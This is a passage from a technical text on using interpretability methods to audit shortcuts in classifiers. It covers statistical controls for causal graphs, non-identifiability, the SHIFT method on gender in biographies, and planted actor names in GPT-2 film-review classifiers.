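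Evaluations also differ in which connections they keep. Some keep every outgoing connection of a node in the graph, including connections that the graph doesn't contain. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised a graph's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections in the graph. An auditor who wants to make claims about connections should keep only those in the graph.

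Marks and colleagues measured both scores on a grammar task, in which Pythia-70M has to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, such as "are" after "the parents". Fewer than 100 learned features explained most of the behaviour, while a graph of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Ablating a few of the features eliminated the model's performance on the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

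The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. The feature graphs also include error nodes, each of which can carry much more information than a single neuron, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues started measuring at layer 2 because the word-specific nodes in earlier layers may not apply to new sentences, but an auditor looking for a shortcut based on one word would need to include those layers.

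A graph that people can read may be much less faithful than the best graph the method can produce. For one type of sentence, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold so that they could label every node by hand. The resulting graph had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. The labels describe an understandable algorithm, but it doesn't account for about four-fifths of the behaviour.

### Comparing with random graphs

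None of these scores means much until the auditor knows what a graph of randomly chosen nodes would get. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides this comparison for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. These are its results for a vision transformer trained on labelled images:

| Graph | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% |
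| Neurons | 61.4% | 94.2% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% |

Each figure, including the 94.1%, summarises the faithfulness of graphs of several sizes rather than of a single graph, with scores above 1 counted as 1. Feature graphs also scored higher than neuron graphs for two other vision transformers, with 85.1% against 42.8% for one and 82.3% against 32.4% for the other.

In the last column, ablating random features destroyed 78.1% of the behaviour, so a graph could score well on a removal test without containing anything specific to the class. Faithfulness separates the chosen features from random ones much better.

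The same paper tests the links by ablating the graph's nodes in one layer and measuring how far the activations of the graph's nodes in later layers fall. The average fall was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random graphs. The chosen nodes influence one another more than random ones do, but the evidence for the links is weaker than the evidence for the nodes.

To check whether the "wolf" graph is specific to its class, the auditor ablates it and measures the damage to other classes. Comparison with random graphs does not test this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports the equivalent test on language models. Ablating graphs made of large components, such as attention heads, damaged other tasks as much as the graphs' own. Graphs of neurons were far more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. Both kinds had passed the usual test of whether the model needs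 them. The paper still describes such graphs as useful, provided researchers are more careful about what they claim.

### Finding things that are not there

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

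A causal graph can also include false positives when the auditor tests many nodes. If none of the 84 nodes in LeNet's last hidden layer affected the class and the auditor tested each at the 0.05 level, an average of 84 × 0.05 = 4.2 would pass by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁴, or about 99%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Here the level becomes 0.05/84, or about 0.0006, which raises the cut-off for z from 1.96 to about 3.4. This keeps the chance of any false find below 5%, but it discards weak nodes that matter. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and is designed to keep false finds to about 5% of the accepted nodes on average. To accept ten nodes, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 × 10/84, or about 0.006.

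With 30,000 learned features, about 1,500 could pass by chance, and the Bonferroni-corrected significance level would be less than two in a million. A better approach is to shortlist nodes using half of the images, then test only the shortlisted nodes on the other half. With a shortlist of 20, the corrected level is 0.0025. These corrections don't remove nearly constant nodes like those described earlier, because their large z values are not due to chance.

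*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that correcting for many tests is not enough. Researchers have obtained plausible saliency maps, learned features and causal explanations from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes running the whole method on such networks as a control. The auditor gives the same architecture new random weights B times, builds a graph each time and records its score. The p-value is

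(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose the real graph has a faithfulness of 0.8. If none of 20 random networks reaches 0.8, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the auditor can't rule out that the method would find a graph this faithful in almost any network.

The paper tried this control on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than they did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. They did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on those of models with random weights, so the control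 doesn't reject every probe result.

*The Dead Salmons* itself calls this a low bar. A graph that passes has captured something that depends on the learned weights, but it could still be the wrong thing. Other controls are narrower. For instance, randomising only one block of layers tests whether that block's learned weights matter.

The paper argues more broadly that an explanation is a statistical estimate. A graph is a simplified model that predicts how the network would respond to certain interventions, and the auditor infers it from a limited number of runs. The auditor should therefore report it with error bars and the alternatives the evidence has not ruled out. For example, the snow node has an average effect of −1.2 with a standard deviation of 1 over 400 photographs, which gives a 95% interval of about −1.3 to −1.1.

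*The Dead Salmons* answers the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework by noting that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. It largely agrees that explanations should be judged by their usefulness, but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a control. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. This matters for audits because if a graph only suggests that snow might be a cue, and the auditor then confirms it by editing photographs, the evidence for the finding comes from the edits.

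### Causes that hide one another

The opposite error is to miss a node that matters. In the earlier case, two nodes respond to snow, and either can fully activate a later node. Call the two nodes A and B, and suppose the later node adds 2 to the "wolf" logit when fully activated.

| Intervention | Logit with snow | Logit without snow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| Switch A off | 5 | 3 |
| Switch B off | 5 | 3 |
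| Switch both off | 3 | 3 |
| Switch A on | 5 | 5 |

Switching off both nodes together lowers the logit by 2, which is the whole effect of the snow. Testing one node at a time would miss this effect.

Completeness can also expose the problem. If we count only the 2 logits that come from snow, a graph that contains A but not B has a faithfulness of 1, because A is enough by itself. Its completeness is also 1, because B is enough once A is removed. Only the graph with both nodes gets the ideal scores, which are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

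Testing every pair becomes impractical as the graph grows. There are 3,486 pairs among 84 nodes and about 450 million among 30,000, and testing pairs could still miss a cue shared by three nodes. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of nodes step by step instead of trying every combination. He also recommends injecting activity into inactive nodes, as in the table's last row. Switching A on in a photograph without snow raises the logit by 2, so the auditor can detect A's effect without knowing about B. An auditor who has already named the nodes can also ablate together all those that respond to snow.

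A backup that takes over only after an ablation is harder to spot. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed much more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less.

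In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 2.0 to the logit would show an ablation effect of only about −0.6, and a threshold of 1 would exclude it. The auditor can detect this by repeating the ablation while holding all later layers at their original values. The effect is then −2.0, and the difference of 1.4 is the compensation.

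McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal. They tested whole layers of a language model, so their results don't show how strongly single nodes in an image classifier compensate for one another.

On redundancy, Mueller similarly concedes that causes in neural networks often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. When he wrote in 2024, nobody had shown that large language models contain groups of nodes that completely hide one another's effects. Yavuz has since found separate groups that could each change a model's answer, which makes such hiding more plausible. Mueller also argues that missing a few causes can do harm, because networks may encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others. If shortcuts are among them, a graph would miss the features the auditor is looking for.

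### Different graphs that pass the same checks

A graph with only A, a graph with only B, and a graph with both are equally faithful. Preferring the smallest graph does not help, because A and B are interchangeable. This is called non-identifiability: the evidence cannot single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons* shows that a richer test can resolve it here. A graph with only B wrongly predicts that switching A on will do nothing, and a graph with only A is wrong about B in the same way, so only the graph with both nodes passes.

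In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties in networks small enough that they could check every possible graph. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 graphs that reproduced its output perfectly. They then interpreted each graph by assigning its neurons simple logical functions, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per graph.

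The problem increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for classifiers with many classes. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid graphs.

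These are toy networks, so the count is a poor guide to how many graphs a real classifier would have. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. Later work has found the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for two graphs that are both faithful within a set tolerance but hardly overlap.

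Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This is often right for an audit. An auditor can learn that the classifier uses snow from either a graph with only A or a graph with only B.

The reply fails when only one of the graphs shows the shortcut. Suppose node A responds to snow, node B responds to a wolf's yellow eyes, and either is enough to produce the label "wolf". On photographs of wolves in snow, both nodes are active, so a graph with only A and a graph with only B are equally faithful, but only the graph with A shows the shortcut. Photographs of huskies on snow would show that the graph with only B is incomplete, because it would fail to predict the "wolf" labels. Photographs of wolves on grass would do the same for the graph with only A.

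### Other samples and other settings

In practice, the auditor sees only that a second run gives a different graph. A common measure of overlap is the number of edges the two graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two graphs with 100 edges each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or about 0.56.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports the same average overlap for three language models. It rebuilt each graph on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset, with examples drawn at random with replacement. New datasets of the same kind gave a higher overlap, 0.79. Resampling repeats some examples and omits others, so it may exaggerate how much a graph would change with fresh data.

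Changing the settings had a larger effect. For a task about completing a range of years, two versions of the same method produced graphs with 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the graphs disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of examples, so an auditor who looked only at this error rate would have no reason to prefer either.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested what this means for an official audit. He fixed his analysis plan in advance, then tried to build a graph of how GPT-2 small performs one task under each of 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Fewer than half produced a graph. He converted each graph into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying which layers were mainly responsible and how large the graph was. Two randomly chosen graphs led to different statements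 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers.

The headline figure overstates the disagreement, since much of it comes from graph size. When Mahale compared graphs of the same size and looked only at which layers they named, the statements differed 27% of the time, against 38% for random graphs. A 27% rate is still high for a question as basic as where in the network a behaviour happens. The result also comes from one task in one small model, and an auditor would more often ask which cue the model uses than which layers it uses.

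Bayat Makou and colleagues offer the best defence of the methods. They built 75 graphs of a copying task in five language models, varying how common the copied words were. The graphs looked different, but edges found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the graphs' performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two. They conclude that the method returns one of many equivalent graphs each time.

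Mahale disputes this for his own graphs, because pairs of them got the same examples right hardly more often than chance would predict. But a third of his graphs had only ten edges, and graphs of the least accurate sizes were right only about half the time. We can't expect graphs that barely perform the task to perform it in the same way. At the most accurate sizes, where the graphs were right about 95% of the time, low agreement means only that they made their few errors on different examples. The two results are therefore compatible, since graphs that do the task well may be interchangeable even if poorly chosen settings produce many that do it badly.

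*CircuitKIT* also found its graphs fairly stable, with overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds. It compared nodes instead of edges, which probably raises the overlap, and it kept the settings fixed.

### What more data can fix

More photographs reduce sampling variation. Using four times as many halves the standard error of each effect, so fewer nodes move in and out of the graph between runs.

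At a fixed significance level, the number of false finds stays at about four in 84 however many photographs are used, but more photographs make those finds easier to dismiss. If effects have a standard deviation of 1, a node with no real effect passes on 25 photographs only if its measured effect averages about 0.39 or more. On 10,000 photographs, an average of only 0.02 is enough to pass, so a minimum effect size of 0.1 would remove the node.

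More data of the same kind doesn't resolve redundancy or non-identifiability. A million photographs of wolves in snow would still not separate the snow node from the node for yellow eyes, so the auditor needs different photographs or different interventions. More data would also do little to reduce the disagreement caused by the choice of settings. In Mahale's experiment, fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Fixing the output measure lowered it to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single setting, so the auditor should choose the output measure before building the graph.

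To handle the remaining variation, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, much as Anani and colleagues vote on nodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a graph stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Mahale instead checks how often the conclusion stays the same, and would accept it only if at least 80% of defensible settings lead to it.

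Mahale's approach suits an audit better, because the finding can be stable even when the graph is not. With 100 resamples and four reasonable settings, the auditor would have 400 graphs. If 380 of them contained a node that responds to snow, whether or not it was always the same node, the auditor could report that figure.

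## Auditing text classifiers: gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

A graph can pass all these checks and still be useless for finding shortcuts. The best evidence on whether graphs help comes from classifiers in which researchers planted a shortcut themselves, because they can then compare the audit's findings with the shortcut they planted. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues) used gender in short biographies as the shortcut, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews.

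### Nurses and professors

Bias in Bios is a dataset of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues drew a training set from it that contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender alone is enough to predict every label correctly. Their test set, also drawn from Bias in Bios, contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

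The classifier adds a single linear layer to Pythia-70M, whose weights stay fixed. Marks and colleagues averaged the residual stream near the end of the model over all tokens in each biography, and trained the layer to predict "professor" or "nurse" from that average.

On the test set, the classifier got 61.9% of the professions right. If we read "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man", it got 87.4% of the genders right. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% on that second measure. Let a be its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and b its accuracy on everyone else. Then

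(a + b)/2 = 0.619 and (a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.874,

which gives an a of about 99% and a b of about 24%. The classifier was almost always right about male professors and female nurses, and wrong about three-quarters of the female professors and male nurses.

The graph is for an auditor who must discover this from the training data alone. Two of the four groups are missing from that data, so nobody can compute worst-group accuracy from it. An auditor who also had the test set would hardly need the graph.

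### Reading 67 features

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. The auditor builds a graph of learned features for the classifier, inspects each feature and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The auditor can then retrain the linear layer on the same biased data.

The biographies do not come in contrasting pairs, so Marks and colleagues used the gradient method described earlier to estimate how setting each feature to zero would change the loss. The resulting graph had 67 features. To interpret a feature, they looked at the passages in the Pile, a large collection of general text, that activated it most, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it.

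The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features to be irrelevant to profession. One feature responds to words about women in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, so they ablated it. They kept another that responds to "RN" and "nurse", because those words are relevant to profession. Many of the other features detect gendered pronouns or names.

A feature's name can be wrong when two properties always occur together. In the training biographies, a feature for "she" and a feature for nursing would activate on the same people. Using general text helps because the Pile mentions plenty of women who are not nurses, which makes it possible to tell the two features apart.

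These are the results on the test set:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features chosen with test-set labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with test-set labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
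| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ablation alone removed most of the dependence on gender. Retraining then brought the classifier close to the oracle, even though gender still predicted every label in the retraining data. Presumably the ablation had removed most of the gender information available to the linear layer, so the layer had to rely on profession.

The concept bottleneck starts with a list of relevant concepts instead of irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues listed 20 words, including "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "sabbatical", measured how similar the model's representation of each biography was to each word, and trained a classifier on those 20 numbers. This worked fairly well, but the numbers still contained some gender information, perhaps because the model's representation of a word like "nurse" includes an association with women.

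The comparison with features chosen using labels is the most encouraging for human auditors. For this comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The human readers, who had no such labels, did equally well on average and 13 points better on the worst group.

### Why they abandoned the neuron version

Marks and colleagues also tried to use SHIFT on neurons, but they could not interpret enough of them to decide which to remove. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to sentences containing capital letters or numbers. It could have been relevant to gender, profession, both or neither. They also asked people to rate the interpretability of the 30 most influential features and the 30 most influential neurons from 0 to 100. The features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0.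 The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI alignment, so other people might have found both features and neurons harder to interpret.

They then gave neurons an advantage by using the balanced labels to choose 55 of them, but the classifier's output still matched gender 73.2% of the time. This suggests that the neurons' information about gender, besides being hard to read, was also more spread out or more mixed with information about profession.

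I think this comparison is slightly biased against neurons. In the earlier grammar task, a graph needed far more neurons than features, so removing 55 of each is not an equal intervention. Marks and colleagues also counted the individual numbers in the residual stream as neurons, and these are probably harder to interpret than MLP neurons. An auditor with today's automated descriptions might not have to give up so early.

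They later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The graph had 46 features, and they judged all but three irrelevant. Ablating the other 43 lowered gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5%, but raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and to only 50.0% in the worst group. The remaining errors no longer followed gender, so the ablation had apparently also removed much of what the classifier used to recognise professions. Retraining fixed this, bringing accuracy to 95.0% overall and 92.9% in the worst group. As a control, they ablated the same number of random features in both models, and accuracy barely changed.

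### Would deleting a few words do as well?

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to validate the method. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the embedding, the list of numbers that the model assigns to each token before the first layer. An embedding feature can respond to the word "she" but not to its context. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as high as when all 55 were ablated. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

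The post then tries a method without autoencoders, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a new linear layer on what is left. This gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. But that classifier used an early layer of Pythia-70M. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave only 86.5%, so SHIFT with retraining was better at that layer. With another model, the embeddings alone gave 92.7%, so the task barely requires a language model.

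Deleting gendered words is much simpler than SHIFT and worked about as well, which is a strong objection to using SHIFT as a repair. It is a weaker objection to using the graph as an audit, because an auditor has to suspect gender before deleting the words, and reading the 67 features could reveal it. The auditor could then delete the words without ablating any features.

More worryingly, the graph may have worked only because the shortcut consisted of a few common words. A classifier might instead rely on a writer's tone or level of confidence, which no short list of words would capture, and the experiment gives little evidence about such cases. It is mildly reassuring that the 45 features beyond the embedding removed a good part of the bias on their own. The post recommends harder tests, such as separating correctness from flattery in a reward model, and says no one is known to have tried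 this with SHIFT.

Marks and colleagues also knew what they were looking for when they read the features, because they had built the training set around gender. They say that SHIFT works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance", and the procedure does not use the gender labels. A stricter test would give the graph to people who did not know the cue, along with graphs of classifiers that had no planted shortcut.

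The audit was also easier because gender predicted the label in every biography. Features for gender therefore reduced the loss throughout the training data, so they appeared near the top of the graph. A cue that held in 70% of the biographies would have smaller average effects and might fall below the threshold.

### Better autoencoders

General-purpose autoencoders may have no feature for a rare cue. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to fix this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by specialising existing autoencoders. They used five biographies from Bias in Bios as a search query, retrieved eight million tokens of related text from the Pile, and trained the autoencoders further on that text. The number of features active at the same threshold rose from 602 to 908.

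Before retraining, SHIFT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with the specialised autoencoders and 76.0% with the originals. After retraining, the gap almost disappeared (89.5% against 89.0%).

Part of the 12.5-point gain may come from how the features were chosen rather than from the autoencoders. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels to choose which features to ablate, instead of reading the features, and tried different numbers of features to find the best. Their figures for the original autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, so the comparison seems to mix two ways of choosing features. This version of SHIFT also requires the balanced labels that the method was designed to do without.

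Their other experiment, which is more useful to an auditor, cut each original autoencoder down to an eighth of its features to imitate one that lacks the features a task needs. Worst-group accuracy was then only 48.6% after SHIFT, and 57.1% after retraining. When they specialised the reduced autoencoders before applying SHIFT, the figures were 78.8% and 88.5%. An auditor who ablated every suspicious feature in an incomplete autoencoder could therefore believe that the shortcut was gone when much of it remained.

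### A benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included a version of this procedure in a set of tests for comparing autoencoders. It is called spurious correlation removal. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes it, the test trains a probe on biased data and automatically ablates the features that contribute most to a separate probe for the spurious label. It then measures the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, without retraining it. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

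(accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy).

On this scale, the original SHIFT result on Pythia-70M would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The benchmark seems to be a poor way for an auditor to choose an autoencoder. Chanin (2026) tested it in three ways in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first scored the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. When the test ablated ten features, the average score was 0.174, and the scores of two single runs had to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 features, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086.

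Next, he scored four autoencoders repeatedly during training. When he ablated ten features, two of the autoencoders scored worse as training went on. When he ablated 500, the scores also declined, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

Finally, Chanin built artificial activations from a known list of features, so he could measure each autoencoder's quality exactly. A perfect autoencoder, with the true features built in, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test ablated 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64 between score and true quality. He recommends that people stop using the test.

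His results do not undermine the SHIFT experiment, which measured the effect on one classifier rather than ranking autoencoders. But the low scores on Gemma-2-2B are a reason not to expect 0.86 elsewhere. The benchmark uses one autoencoder in the middle of the model, while Marks and colleagues covered the embedding and every layer, so in their experiment gender information had fewer ways to bypass the ablation.

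Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated features in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, to reduce demographic stereotypes, and checked whether the model could still recognise demographic groups. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession without making the model worse at recognising names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better. An auditor who used only one of these methods could therefore miss some kinds of bias. The study examined a language model's associations rather than a trained classifier, so it supports the ablation step of SHIFT more than the search for unknown shortcuts.

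### Actors in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues studied a much rarer cue than gender, which occurs in almost every biography. They took film reviews from IMDb, used software to find the actors' names and replaced some of them. In one version, they inserted the name of Tom Hanks, the "good" actor, only into positive reviews and the name of Nicolas Cage, the "bad" actor, only into negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily. Each example was a two-sentence excerpt, usually containing a name.

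They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 of these excerpts. The prompt listed "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and they compared the logits of those two letters. They repeated this with four pairs of actors and tested each model on about 10,000 reviews, each with its original actor, with the good actor and with the bad one. These are the average accuracies when the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training data:

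| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 29.8 points, and the good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 36.5 points. Eshuijs and colleagues use the average of the two drops, about 33 points, as their measure of the shortcut's effect. Across models, accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor's name ranged from 15.7% to 55.9%, depending on the pair of names.

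In describing the training data, they mistakenly give the frequency used for most of the experiments as "0.03% (i.e. 72 reviews)". The correct figure is about 0.3% (72 out of 24,862), which they also give with the accuracy results.

Even 72 reviews is very few for such a large effect. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the models misclassified nearly every review that had the wrong actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the data and only 80% of an actor's reviews had the matching label.

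### From the name to the label

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find where in GPT-2 the name has its effect. They took 200 positive reviews containing the bad actor's name and made a copy of each, replacing the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. They then replaced one component's output with its output on the copy, let only the final layer receive the change, and measured how much the difference between the two label logits changed.

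The largest effects came from a few attention heads near the end of the model, most of all head 11.2, which is in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) Heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller effects. The MLP blocks had almost no direct effect, but when the researchers passed the change only to what these heads copy, the MLP blocks had large effects, especially the first.

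This gives a short path in which the first MLP block adds information about the actor to the residual stream at the name's tokens. The late heads then attend to those tokens and copy information to the last token, which pushes the output towards "negative". Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and the information it copied from the planted name favoured the "negative" label more strongly.

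Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes "premature decisions" before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 can use only earlier tokens at each position, so the information at the actor's name cannot depend on anything after it. But "decision" is too strong a word, because the heads that use this information only add to one side of a sum. The rest of the review can outweigh them, as it did for more than half of the positive reviews with the bad actor's name.

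They also tested whether this path was enough to produce the shortcut. They ran the model on reviews with a random name but gave the path the activations it would have had with the bad actor's name:

| Review | Random name | Bad actor | Random name, path from bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The path reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. It is an important part of the mechanism, but a graph with only this path would leave out about a third or more of the shortcut. Some of the rest may run through later MLP blocks, which also affected the heads.

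The heads varied between models. Head 11.2 was among the top three for the bad actor's name in three of the four models, each trained with a different pair of actors. In the fourth, the top three were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6. All four models started from the same pretrained GPT-2, which probably explains why they overlap this much. As the planted names became rarer, the path spread across more components that each contributed a little, so rare shortcuts may be harder to isolate.

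### Finding the name without patching

Path patching requires a suspect, because someone has to swap the name. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore turned their result into a method that scores every token in a review, which they call head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose output strongly favours either label. A token's score is then the sum, over those heads, of

(attention to the token) × (how far the information copied from it would move the label logits).

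If a head places half its attention on the word "Cage", and the information it copies from there would change the difference between the logits by 4, that head contributes 2 to the score.

They compared this with two established methods. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the wolf-and-husky paper, removes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Integrated gradients applies the averaged gradient described earlier to the input tokens instead of nodes. For each of 1,000 positive reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues recorded the score each method gave to the bad actor's name and to a random name in the same place.

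One measure of success is the chance that a planted name scores higher than a random one. Head-based attribution and LIME did about equally well on this, and both beat integrated gradients. A second measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between the average scores of planted and random names by the spread of the scores. A wider gap makes it easier for an auditor to choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted. Head-based attribution did best on this measure. It also took much less computation than LIME, since it runs the model once per review and LIME runs it a thousand times or more.

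This test is easier than a real audit because it compares a planted name with a random name, while an auditor would have to notice the planted name among all the other words in the review. Head-based attribution also has an advantage, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it around the path that this kind of shortcut takes.

The researchers also looked at some reviews without planted names, with promising results. In one that ended with the rating "4/10", their method gave by far the highest score to the "10", while the other two methods gave the rating little weight. A rating is a natural shortcut because a model can use it without using the rest of the review. In another review, the highest-scoring token was part of the name of the director Quentin Tarantino. This may also be a natural shortcut, but nobody tested whether changing the name would change the prediction.

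The wrong word can also get a high score. GPT-2 may collect information about a whole sentence at its final full stop, and a head that reads it there would give the full stop a high score. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it is a reason to test any high-scoring token by editing the text.

### Removing the heads

As a repair, they ablated the heads that their method had selected. The effect of the shortcut fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than a point. (The 30 is lower than the earlier 33 because this experiment seems to use one model instead of the average of four.)

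The remaining 6 points are unevenly divided. After the ablation, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, from 82.2% to 81.4%, but the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, from 73.1% to 61.8%. An auditor who checked only the bad actor would have concluded that the repair was complete. Other heads may carry more of the good actor's effect, or later heads may compensate for the ablated ones, a possibility that Eshuijs and colleagues mention.

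### What each audit needed to know

The two audits started from different knowledge:

| | Gender in biographies | Actors in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the cue | Not needed to build the graph | Needed for path patching |
| Examples for the graph | Biased training data | Pairs of reviews that differ only in the name |
| Extra networks | An autoencoder for each component | None |
| Human judgement | Deciding whether each of 67 features is relevant | Choosing suitable neutral names |
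| Data for checking the repair | Biographies from all four groups | Reviews with the names swapped |

SHIFT requires less knowledge of the shortcut but more preparation of the model. In both cases, the researchers still needed to know what the shortcut was to confirm that the repair had worked. An auditor who learned from the graph that the classifier used gender would still have to find some female professors and male nurses, or edit the biographies as UNMASK edits sentence pairs.

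SHIFT would probably have missed the actors because it ranks features by their average effect over the training data. Suppose an autoencoder had a feature for Nicolas Cage, and ablating it raised the loss by 5 on each of the 72 reviews that contained his planted name and had no effect on the others. The average effect over all 24,862 reviews would be 5 × 72/24,862, or about 0.014. At the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for the biographies, the feature would not have appeared in the graph, even though the name could change the model's answer on a large share of the reviews that contained it.

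Path patching avoids this problem because every pair of reviews contains the name, but it works only if the auditor already suspects that actor. For a rare cue that nobody suspects, scoring the words of individual reviews is more promising than averaging over the whole dataset. The auditor could collect the words that repeatedly score high despite having no obvious bearing on sentiment, then swap each one to see whether the prediction changes.

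## Auditing image classifiers: graffiti on freight cars and backgrounds behind birds

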